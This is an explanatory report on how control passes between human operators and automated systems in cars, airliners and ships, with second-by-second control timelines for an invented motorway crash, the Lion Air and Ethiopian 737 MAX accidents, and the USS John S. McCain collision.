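# Handover between human operators and automated systems in transport: how it fails and how to audit it

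## Who is in control: the terms and the recorders

Many cars, aircraft and ships can steer or hold their speed without human help for part of a journey, while a person on board supervises or waits. Control therefore passes between people and automated systems, sometimes many times in one trip. A handover is any such transfer, in either direction. A takeover is a handover from the system to the human. A takeover request is the system's signal, usually a sound with a message on the display, that the human must take control. Accidents cluster around handovers because the person and the system may each leave a task to the other, or work against each other on the same task.

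SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation that engineers and regulators use, strongly discourages phrases such as "the driver has control", because "control" has separate technical, legal and popular meanings. Investigators can hardly avoid the word, but they can separate five questions: who is moving the controls, who the display shows is in charge, whom the system has signalled to act, who believes they are in control, and who is legally responsible. On an ordinary drive, the answer to all five is the same person. An invented case shows how the answers can differ.

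A woman is going home on a motorway in a car with two automated systems. The traffic-jam system does all the driving in slow queues, and she may read while it runs. The everyday system keeps the car centred in its lane and maintains its speed, but she must supervise it. At 18:04:00 the traffic-jam system is driving and she is looking at her phone. At 18:04:10 the queue speeds up beyond the system's limit, a chime sounds and a takeover request appears. At 18:04:14 she takes hold of the wheel and presses the button that ends automated driving. A small grey icon shows that the everyday system is on stand-by, but she assumes it has come on. She drops her phone and looks down for it, her hands resting on the wheel. At 18:04:19 the road bends and the car scrapes the barrier.

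At 18:04:17 nobody was steering. The driver believed that the car was, but the takeover request had gone to her, and the display showed that she was in charge, if she could read the icon. She was probably legally responsible, because she had switched the system off herself. Five seconds earlier, the car was doing all the driving and asking her to take over. Whether she or the manufacturer would have been responsible for a crash at that moment depends on the country.

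### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0, which has none, to Level 5, which can drive wherever a person could. Most of the difficulty with handovers arises at the levels in between.

At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and sets the speed. The driver watches the road throughout, deals with whatever the system fails to recognise, and remains responsible for driving. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2025) gives Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise as examples. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving under set conditions. A fallback user, normally the person in the driver's seat, need not supervise it but must respond to takeover requests and notice obvious mechanical failures, such as a broken suspension. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot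 of 2022 was a Level 3 system. At Level 4 the system needs no fallback user. If it cannot continue and nobody takes over, it brings the vehicle to a safe state by itself, usually a controlled stop. This state is called a minimal risk condition (SAE International's term) or a mitigated risk condition. A Level 4 car may still prompt a passenger to drive when the motorway ends. Newly Possible's plain-language guide, *Driving Automation Definitions*, distinguishes trips on which a person must drive if prompted "in order to maintain safety", as at Level 3, from trips on which they must do so only "in order to reach your destination".

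Every system below Level 5 is designed to work only in certain conditions, which can include the type of road, speed, weather, light or place. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. By definition, Level 3 and 4 systems monitor the limits of their domain and do not run outside them, but Level 2 systems are not guaranteed to do either. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international approval rule for Level 2 systems from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), allows for limits that a system cannot detect, provided the manufacturer documents them and satisfies the authority that the system remains safe. A Level 2 driver can therefore leave the domain without any signal.

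Two features of the SAE scheme matter to crash investigators. First, a level describes what the manufacturer intended, and no test can measure it. A fallback user who has fallen asleep at Level 3 is still, in SAE's terms, the fallback user. Second, the level applies to whichever function is active, so one car may run at Levels 0, 2 and 3 within ten minutes. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction* proposes a "dynamic" level, which changes during the drive, as a better guide to safety than the static label. SAE International's own text already comes close to this, though advertisements and news reports tend to attach a single level to the whole car.

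None of this settles who is liable. SAE International describes its roles as technical, not legal. For Level 2, UNECE explicitly states that the driver always remains responsible.

### Authority, override and disengagement

A system's authority covers what it is allowed and physically able to command, how strongly and how often, and whether a human can stop it. Authority varies independently of the level of automation. A system that can repeatedly push an aircraft's nose down has far more authority than a lane-centring system that can turn the wheel only gently. Regulators can cap authority. UNECE, for example, limits the force a driver needs to override a Level 2 system's steering to 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

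Designers choose how authority moves between driver and car. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs in a driving simulator. Under "traded control", a twist of more than 0.2 newton-metres on the wheel cut the system's authority to zero. Once the driver's effort had stayed below that threshold for more than a second, the system's steering force gradually built up again. Under "haptic shared control", driver and system steered at the same time, and the driver could feel the system's force on the wheel. It is fairly clear who is steering at most moments under traded control, but there is no clear answer under shared control. In every automated trial, the car followed a path into a motorcyclist, without warning, unless the driver stepped in. The more the two steering efforts opposed each other, the less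 the drivers felt that the car understood them. The 24 participants were all aged 23 to 36 and from one university's circle, and George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary. Still, the traded-control design shows how unobtrusive a handover can be, because it had no warning sounds and drivers began to give the steering back if they relaxed for just over a second.

An override is a human input that prevails over the system on one control, while the system may stay active on others. A disengagement is the end of the system's control of the vehicle, whether the system or the human brings it about. Under UNECE's rule for Level 2, pressing the accelerator harder than the system does is an override, and the system resumes control of speed afterwards. Braking harder than the system also overrides it, but then the driver must take a separate action before it resumes. The same rule distinguishes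 "on" from "active": a system on stand-by is on and producing no steering or speed commands. (It also uses "driver disengagement" for an inattentive driver, which has nothing to do with disengaging the system.)

The same steering movement can be an override in one car and a disengagement in another. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 American owners of cars with Level 2 systems for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. Steering within the lane switched off lane centring in the Tesla and General Motors cars of that time, but not in the Ford and Nissan cars. Most owners in every group thought that lane centring stayed on in their car. Mueller and colleagues had already screened out 1,491 people who could not find basic information on a picture of the dashboard, such as whether the car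 was helping to steer, so owners in general may well understand less than those surveyed.

### Why people are badly placed to take over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. It mainly covers process plants such as power stations, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

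Automation makes both tasks harder. Manual skill fades without practice, especially the sense of how much to do and when, so a once expert operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge that people seldom use also becomes harder to recall. Operators need to know what the process is currently doing, and working that out takes time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn. Monitoring doesn't reliably keep operators up to date, because even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Automation can also hide a growing fault from the operator by correcting for it until it is beyond correction. Operators take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

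Bainbridge concluded that if a process can go wrong within seconds, an automatic system has to respond. If nobody can build a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Experiments on takeover time suggest that cars fit this description worryingly well.

In her paper she argues from other people's studies, and not all of the argument carries over to transport. Most motorists still drive by hand much of the time, so lost attention is probably a bigger problem for them than lost skill. The balance may differ for airline pilots and ships' crews. Her core argument has lasted, though. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

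### Mode confusion

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode a system is in or what that mode does. It can lead an alert, skilled person to do the wrong thing by acting correctly for a mode the system is not in. The woman on the motorway experienced mode confusion from 18:04:14.

An early case of the problem occurred in 1990, when an Airbus A320 came down short of the runway at Bangalore. Its automation had entered a descent mode that kept the engines at idle and held the target speed by adjusting the aircraft's pitch. Pilots could enter this mode in three ways. One was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off near the previously selected altitude, though the same action had a different effect at other times. The crew discovered the mode about ten seconds before impact.

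Drivers can make the same error in cars with several levels of automation. For *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) had sixteen people drive a modified Volvo on a public highway near Gothenburg, using manual driving, Level 2 and an apparent Level 3 that was really a hidden driver in the back seat. Participants switched Level 2 off without meaning to, lost track of the current mode, and were unsure what the car was doing after they had ended Level 3. Where the car could not detect lane markings, Level 2 stopped steering but kept holding the speed, so the driver's task changed within a single mode. Kim and colleagues include "role confusion" under the same heading, meaning that a driver may know the mode and still misjudge what they have to do in it. The researchers had told participants to leave Level 3 only by pressing two buttons, never by braking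 or steering, which may have made the switch less natural than in a car on sale but cannot explain the errors with Level 2.

A driver's beliefs are also hard to establish. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, point out that researchers often infer drivers' understanding from their behaviour. But a driver who does not brake may expect the car to brake, or may not have seen the obstacle. Driver monitoring systems (sensors and software that judge whether the driver is attentive) provide only limited evidence. They detect hands, eyes and head position, but UNECE acknowledges that they cannot directly assess whether the driver is thinking about the road.

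### What the recorders keep

Airliners carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores the aircraft's motion, the positions of the pilots' controls and the control surfaces, and many of the automation's modes. The cockpit voice recorder stores speech, alarms and other sounds, although many units in service keep only the last two hours. Large merchant ships carry a voyage data recorder, which stores position, speed, heading, the radar picture, sound on the bridge, and rudder and engine orders and the responses to them. International rules do not require one on warships. These recorders capture what people believed only if they said it aloud. Crews often do because they talk to each other, but a motorist driving alone usually does not, and cars have no voice recorder.

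A car's event data recorder normally sits in the airbag control unit and keeps a few seconds of speed, braking and steering data around an impact. The 2006 American rule that shaped these devices requires no data about automation, according to *New developments on EDR (Event Data Recorder) for automated vehicles* (Böhm, Kubjatko and colleagues, 2020). A recorder that meets the rule may therefore show how fast a car was going without showing whether the driver or the automated system was setting the speed. The recorded speed is the indicated speed, which can be 10% out under full braking. Many collisions leave no record. *Investigating Accidents Involving Highly Automated Vehicles* (Kreutner, Lauterwasser and Gwehenberger, 2019) puts the trigger for recording at a change in speed of roughly 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A car that kills a pedestrian or cyclist in a town seldom slows that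 abruptly.

The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) logs when the automation was active, when it issued a takeover request and what followed, whether or not there is a crash. Germany passed a law in 2017 requiring such a record for cars at Level 3 and above. A DSSAD can show whether the driver or the system had the driving task at a given time. It does not record how a collision unfolded, and cars with only Level 2 automation need not have one.

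The fullest record is often the one that the car stores for its manufacturer or sends to it. This record can include camera video, the objects the system had detected and the state of each assistance function. Böhm and colleagues describe a collision between a car and a motorcycle in a 30 km/h zone, where conventional reconstruction could estimate the motorcycle's speed only to within 10 km/h either way. A prosecutor's order secured the car's own video, which showed that the motorcyclist was speeding and that a third vehicle had blocked the driver's view, an obstruction that no other evidence would have revealed.

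Without such an order, the manufacturer generally decides what an independent expert sees. Böhm and colleagues suspect that data that clear a system will reach a court more readily than data that incriminate it. They don't count how many records were withheld, and both they and Kreutner and colleagues, who work for the insurer Allianz, belong to a group that promotes a fuller standard recorder. The manufacturer still has a conflict of interest, because it may be liable, holds the evidence and knows best what it contains.

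### The control timeline

A control timeline combines these records into a second-by-second reconstruction of who was acting on each control, whom the system had signalled to act, and what information the human had received. For the motorway case, it would look like this:

| Time | Who was acting | What the car had signalled | What the driver believed | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:04:00 | Traffic-jam system, on steering and speed | Automated driving active | The car is driving | DSSAD: automation active |
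| 18:04:10 | Traffic-jam system, on both | Takeover request | She must take over, once she notices the chime | DSSAD: time of the request |
| 18:04:14 | Driver presses the button; the system stops | Lane centring on stand-by | Lane centring has come on | DSSAD: driver took over. Manufacturer's data: stand-by |
| 18:04:17 | Nobody, on steering or speed | No new signal | The car is steering | Manufacturer's data: no steering effort; cabin video, if any |
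| 18:04:19 | Nobody, until the car hits the barrier | No new signal | The car is steering, until the impact | Event data recorder: perhaps nothing, after a glancing contact |

The DSSAD entry for 18:04:14 is accurate, but a reader who took "driver took over" to mean "driver was steering" would misunderstand the crash. In a real case, the belief column would rest on the driver's statement and on inference from her actions, so an investigator should mark it as weaker evidence than the rest. Steering, accelerator and brake often need separate columns, because a driver may override one while the system keeps control of the others. The investigator also needs to align the clocks, because a DSSAD records the time of day, whereas an event data recorder records time relative to the impact. A two-second error in aligning them could reverse the apparent order of the takeover request and the driver's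 response.

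## Boeing 737 MAX: software with more authority than its safety assessment covered

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft of the same type crashed near Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, one faulty sensor caused software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Both crews were flying by hand with the autopilot off, and neither had handed control to MCAS.

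### What MCAS was for and what triggered it

The horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the back of an airliner, pivots as a whole to balance the aircraft in pitch. Pilots call this trim. The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the stabilizer's rear edge. KNKT's *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's account of the Lion Air crash, puts the stabilizer's travel at about 17 degrees. The cockpit indicator shows this in units of one degree, with low numbers meaning nose-down. If the stabilizer moves far enough nose-down, the elevators cannot make up for it, however hard the pilots pull.

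Pilots can move the stabilizer with thumb switches on the control wheel (electric trim) or by cranking a trim wheel beside their seats. Either of two cutout switches removes power from the trim motor, disabling both automatic trim and the thumb switches.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. When the wing meets the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack), these engines add lift ahead of the wing, so the nose rises more readily and the control column feels lighter than certification rules allow. MCAS countered this by moving the stabilizer to push the nose down, but only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on one of them, as AP reported in *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

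On a 737, pulling the column back normally stops the stabilizer from trimming nose-down. MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing modified this safeguard so that pulling back did not stop MCAS. The thumb switches still stopped it, but only while the pilot used them and for about five seconds afterwards.

### How its authority grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for steep, fast manoeuvres. That version activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests in 2016 showed that the MAX needed similar help at low speed, where the stabilizer has less effect and must move further. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, which a slow approach to a stall would not meet. Dominic Gates reported in *The Seattle Times* in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the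 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still put the limit at 0.6 degrees.

Flight recorder data confirm the larger figure. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the first activation moved the stabilizer from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds.

MCAS could move the stabilizer by more than 2.5 degrees in total because it reset whenever a pilot trimmed the nose up. If the sensor reading was still high, it activated again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Two full activations separated by a brief nose-up trim input would have taken the Ethiopian stabilizer from 4.6 units to its nose-down stop. According to Gates, the safety analysis had also missed the effect of these resets.

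The assessment also depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the movement, counter it with the column and electric trim, and if necessary follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. In a document that a committee of the US House of Representatives published in 2020, Boeing gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and rated the failure catastrophic if the pilot took longer than ten.

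The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that neither accident crew had responded as the assessment assumed. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabilizer movement but not the other effects of a failed sensor. On the accident flights, the same false reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's speed and altitude displays disagree with the first officer's. The Lion Air crew dealt with these warnings for about two minutes before MCAS first activated.

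Boeing had intended every MAX to display a message when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. About 20% of airlines had bought it. Lion Air had not, so its pilots lacked this useful warning. Boeing discovered the software error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

### Lion Air 610

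The left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. Engineers had fitted it the day before, and their installation test had not revealed the error. On the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, the crew experienced the same repeated nose-down trim and stopped it with the cutout switches. Afterwards they reported the speed and altitude disagreements but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches. The following morning's crew therefore didn't know that the trim had run away or that the switches had stopped it. Boeing's flight manual and training didn't mention MCAS.

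The control timeline below comes from KNKT's reading of the flight data. Times are UTC, seven hours behind Jakarta.

| Time | Software | Pilots | Stabilizer, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:22:33 | Trims nose-down for about 10 seconds as the flaps finish retracting | Extend the flaps again; trim up for 5 seconds | 6.1 to 3.8, then up to 4.7 |
| 23:25:27 to 23:30:42 | 21 activations of 1 to 7 seconds, with the flaps up again | Trim up after every one, usually the captain | Mostly between 4.5 and 6.3 |
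| 23:30:48 | No activation | Captain asks the first officer to take control; he confirms six seconds later | Rises to 5.4 |
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds nose-down | First officer trims up for 1 second | 3.4, then 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | First officer pulls with a force of 29 kg; trims up for 1 second, then 4 | 2.9, then 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | First officer pulls with 37 kg, says the aircraft is flying down, trims up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
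| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | First officer pulls with 42 kg; trims up for 2 seconds | 0.3 |
| 23:31:53 | Activates again; the data end a second later | No further trim recorded | Near the nose-down stop |

For over five minutes the captain held the aircraft roughly in balance by countering MCAS about every fifteen seconds, possibly without knowing what he was countering. KNKT concluded that the crew never identified a runaway stabilizer, and they did not use the cutout switches. The first officer spent much of that time looking for and then reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed.

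Then the captain handed control to the first officer. KNKT's timeline includes no briefing about the trimming. In the last minute, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 24 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about ten. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, faster than the thumb switches could move it back with the flaps up. When the first officer said a second time that the aircraft was flying down, the captain, who was talking to air traffic control, replied that it was OK.

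No cockpit display showed that MCAS was active. The trim wheels turned when it was active, but they also turn in ordinary manual flight, because another automatic function adjusts the trim during take-off and climb. A pilot who noticed the wheels moving could easily have mistaken MCAS for that function.

### Ethiopian 302

After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how to respond to repeated nose-down trim. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions but no formal training. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew had these instructions when their left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off while the right one read about 15.

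The timeline follows the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), again in UTC.

| Time | Automation | Pilots | Stabilizer, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:39:23 | Autopilot engages at the third attempt | Retract the flaps | 5.6, then 4.6 |
| 05:39:56 | Autopilot disconnects itself | Captain pulls back | 4.6 |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS activates for 9 seconds | Captain pulls with about 40 kg, then trims up for 2 seconds | 2.1, then 2.3 |
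| 05:40:22 | MCAS activates for about 7 seconds | Captain trims up for 9 seconds, cutting it short | 2.3 at the end |
| 05:40:38 | No activation | First officer suggests the cutout switches; captain agrees | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands nose-down trim | Switches at cutout, so nothing moves | 2.3 |
| 05:41:47 | No activation | First officer tries the trim wheel by hand: "not working" | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Autopilot fails to engage | Two brief electric trim inputs, so the switches are back on | 2.3 |
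| 05:43:21 | MCAS activates for 5 seconds | Both keep pulling | 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | Recording ends | Aircraft more than 40 degrees nose-down at 500 knots | Not stated |

The autopilot's disconnection was a harmful handover, because MCAS could not act while the autopilot was engaged. Four seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS began to trim.

At about the same time, the flight management computer detected a large difference between the speed readings from the two sides of the aircraft and stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle, which normally sets engine power. This left the crew to control the thrust, but no alert sounded, and the display continued to show "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". For most of the flight, neither the autothrottle nor the crew managed the thrust. The engines stayed near take-off power, and the aircraft exceeded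 its 340-knot speed limit.

The flight recorder did not directly log MCAS activations or the position of the cutout switches. Investigators inferred the activations from the speed and timing of the trim. They took a nose-down command with no movement to mean that at least one switch was at cutout, and a recorded thumb-switch input to mean that both were on. The finding that the crew restored power to the trim motor, perhaps their most disputed action, rests on these inferences about the switches and on a click on the voice recording.

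#### Why the trim wheel would not turn

The cutout switches stopped MCAS, but they also disabled the electric trim that could have corrected the stabilizer, which was still at 2.3 units. The pilots could then move the stabilizer only with the hand wheel. Because it was nose-down, they had to hold the elevators up to stay level, and the air pressing on both surfaces loaded the mechanism that the wheel turns, with the load increasing at higher speeds.

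FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, describes simulator tests of the Ethiopian flight's conditions in which pilots could not turn the wheel by hand above 220 knots. The aircraft was flying at about 340 knots when the first officer tried, and he would have needed around 40 turns. Even at 220 knots, the wheel was "barely movable", with less than one turn completed, according to the bureau's 2020 interim report as quoted in *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, a post on a pilots' forum. A manual backup that is too stiff to turn at high speed gives the pilot much less authority than the checklist implies.

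### Where the investigators disagreed

The Ethiopian bureau gave the crash's probable cause as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS, which it called unrecoverable, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* (2023). The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but wanted the bureau to add the crew's "inadequate use of manual electric trim and management of thrust", as AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps Ethiopian Final Report Max Crash* (2022) reports. The NTSB argued that the aircraft would have remained controllable with less thrust and proper trimming. The bureau left these comments out of its final report, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself.

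France's investigation bureau, the BEA, also considered that the Ethiopian report did not say enough about crew performance. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, the BEA emphasized what happened before MCAS first activated. In that period the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was running, and neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which includes disconnecting the autothrottle.

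The Lion Air data support the NTSB only on the point that electric trim could hold MCAS off, which the Lion Air captain did 21 times. The Ethiopian captain trimmed for a total of eleven seconds before the cutout and recovered less than a tenth of what the first activation had taken. But the Lion Air flight also shows how little margin there was, since a pilot who trimmed in shorter bursts lost the aircraft within a minute. The order of steps was also easy to get wrong. The FAA's directive said that crews *could* use electric trim to relieve the forces before operating the cutout switches, which is weaker than warning them that they might be unable to trim afterwards.

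The American and Ethiopian investigators also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The NTSB (2023) thought a bird had probably torn off its vane. The Ethiopian bureau pointed to earlier electrical faults on the aircraft and said witnesses had found no bird remains near the runway. MCAS would have acted on a false reading from either cause, so the disagreement hardly matters for assessing its design.

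Both sides have a case, but the NTSB's argument is about whether a crew could have recovered. A safety assessment has to establish whether crews in general would recover within seconds, with the alarms sounding. Two of the three crews who met the fault did not.

### What the redesign took away

Boeing announced three changes to MCAS in 2019, and the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

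MCAS now operates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, so it can no longer act on a false reading from one sensor. This change alone would have prevented both accidents, because the sensors differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and by nearly 60 on the Ethiopian one. It would not help if both sensors failed in the same way.

MCAS also activates only once for each high angle-of-attack event. A pilot's trim input no longer allows it to move the stabilizer another 2.5 degrees, so small nose-down movements cannot add up and drive the stabilizer to its stop.

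The last change caps the total movement so that the pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column. Before the redesign, safety depended on pilots recognising the problem and trimming or using the cutout switches in time. With the cap, even a slow or confused crew should be able to hold the aircraft level, so the four-second assumption matters much less.

### Two events in 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 also pitched down without being commanded to, in smooth air at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB text on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's files. The BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* reports that the movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The movement probably occurred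 as control switched between two of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers.

The JetBlue A320's autopilot stayed on, according to a service report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, so the pilots did not have to take over. Their main decision was to divert to Tampa.

Airbus's preliminary assessment identified the computers' software design as a possible contributor. Airbus alerted airlines on 28 November, 29 days after the incident, and European and American regulators issued emergency directives the same day. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* says that the European order covered the A319, A320 and A321 families and required airlines to install serviceable computers. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* describes a dispute over whether solar radiation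 or the switch between computers was to blame. Although the cause is not settled, regulators had the equipment changed after one incident without a death. After Lion Air 610, they had changed the pilots' instructions but left MCAS as it was. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because a replacement was ready for the Airbus computers, whereas Boeing had to redesign MCAS.

On 20 December 2025 Garmin's Autoland, a system with far more authority than MCAS, took over a Beechcraft King Air and landed it safely. Autoland can choose an airport, fly there, talk to air traffic control, land and stop the engines. The aircraft, carrying two pilots and no passengers, had lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that Autoland engaged, and that the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided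 to leave it on. The FAA confirmed to ABC News in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) that the pilot had lost contact with controllers and that Autoland had been active. Garmin called it the system's first use in a real emergency.

Unlike MCAS, Autoland announced what it was doing, and the crew could choose whether to let it continue. But its automated radio calls wrongly reported "pilot incapacitation", according to Particle News' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Realworld Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*, and some early news stories repeated this as fact. The operator later said that both pilots had been conscious and capable throughout, as Aviation A2Z reported in *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane but Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). Controllers listening to the radio would have known that the machine was flying, but they would have wrongly believed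 that nobody on board could take over.

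## USS John S. McCain: steering control moved without the crew knowing

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned across the bow of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The tanker tore a 28-foot hole in the destroyer's side, and ten sailors died. For three minutes, the destroyer's crew had believed the steering had failed. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), steering was available throughout, but a sailor had unintentionally transferred control from the helmsman's station to the one beside it.

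The McCain's software carried out a command that nobody on the bridge knew they had given, unlike the 737 MAX software, which acted on its own while the crews tried to counteract it. Control on the McCain passed mostly between people, but the software determined whose wheel moved the rudder, so an investigator has to ask the same questions.

### The stations and the modes

In 2016 the Navy replaced the McCain's traditional steering controls with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, a touch-screen system made by Northrop Grumman. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica, report that the system would let as few as three sailors run a bridge that had sometimes held a dozen or more.

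Sailors could steer the ship from any of five stations. The helm and the lee helm were side by side at one console, two more stations were also on the bridge, and the fifth, aft steering, was a backup near the stern. The ship had two propeller shafts, each with its own throttle, and sailors could transfer control of each throttle between stations separately, using a drop-down menu. They could also link ("gang") the throttles so a change to one changed both.

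In the computer-assisted modes, two people had to press buttons to transfer steering between stations. In backup manual mode, a sailor at any other station could take control alone. That makes sense on a warship, because if an attack destroys the bridge, sailors elsewhere need to be able to steer without its approval.

The Navy's written guidance made computer-assisted steering the normal mode, but the McCain and similar ships commonly used backup manual, as Soule notes in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a digest of the official reports. The McCain's captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, had reason to distrust the automation. It had issued alerts on 63 occasions that August, most of them about the steering and most quickly fixed. At 04:36, after another false alarm, he ordered backup manual, which he believed connected the console more directly to the steering. That mode also removed the safeguard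 against an accidental transfer of steering control.

### The control timeline

At about 05:19 Sanchez saw the helmsman struggling to hold the course and adjust the speed at the same time. He ordered the crew to split the job, with the helmsman keeping the steering and a sailor at the lee helm taking the throttles. Nobody had mentioned this possibility at the previous day's briefing.

The times and courses below come from the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*. As in any control timeline, the column on what people believed is weaker evidence than the other columns.

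| Time | Event | Station with the steering | Where the crew thought it was | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:19 | Captain orders the throttles moved to the lee helm | Helm | Helm | 230° |
| 05:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helm; the rudder centres | Lee helm | Helm | Not stated |
| 05:20:47 | Port throttle moves to the lee helm; the starboard one stays at the helm | Lee helm | Helm | Not stated |
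| 05:21:00 | Helmsman reports a loss of steering, with the Alnic 582 yards away | Lee helm | Nowhere: they think it has failed | 228.7° |
| 05:22:04 | Starboard throttle moves to the lee helm | Lee helm | Nowhere | 216.1° |
| 05:22:07 | Port shaft slows to 44 rpm; the starboard shaft stays at 87 | Lee helm | Nowhere | Not stated |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering takes control | Aft steering | Aft steering | 194.5° (a second earlier) |
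| 05:23:16 | Helm takes control | Helm | Probably aft steering | Not stated |
| 05:23:24 | Lee helmsman matches the throttles | Helm | Unclear | 182.8° |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes control again | Aft steering | Aft steering | Not stated |
| 05:23:44 | With the rudder 15° right, the turn almost stops | Aft steering | Aft steering | 177° |
| 05:23:58 | The Alnic strikes the McCain | Aft steering | Aft steering | Not stated |

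The US Navy calls the transfer at 05:23:27 the fifth, though its own timeline lists only four.

The helmsman had been holding between one and four degrees of right rudder to counter the current. When the first transfer moved steering to the lee helm, the rudder went to zero, so the ship began to swing left. It turned about 13 degrees between 05:21:00 and 05:22:04.

Uneven thrust then made the turn much faster. Transferring control of the throttles one at a time had unlinked them, so when an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft. He remembered ticking the box that linked them again, but the Navy and the NTSB found that they had stayed separate. Over the next 80 seconds the ship turned another 33 degrees, with the starboard propeller pushing it round.

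Aft steering pushed the ship further left when the sailor there took control without checking the console's rudder setting, which was 33 degrees left. According to Soule, this happened the second time aft steering took control, about half a minute before the collision. Two of the four transfers therefore gave the rudder an unintended order.

### Why nobody found the steering

Both sailors at the console had a display that named the station in control. Miller and colleagues describe it as a small box of green text, a little larger than ordinary print. The helmsman turned the wheel, saw no response and reported a loss of steering, as the Navy had trained him to do. The officers treated the problem as a mechanical failure. They had the crew switch to the reserve steering units, which took about 15 seconds, and sent sailors to aft steering. Sanchez later recalled staring at an indicator that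 showed the rudders at zero while his ship swung left.

The first step of the emergency procedure was to press a large red override button at the helm, which would have brought steering control back there from any other station. The NTSB concluded that pressing it when the helmsman first reported the problem would probably have avoided the collision, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. The helmsman and many of his shipmates thought the button sent control to aft steering instead.

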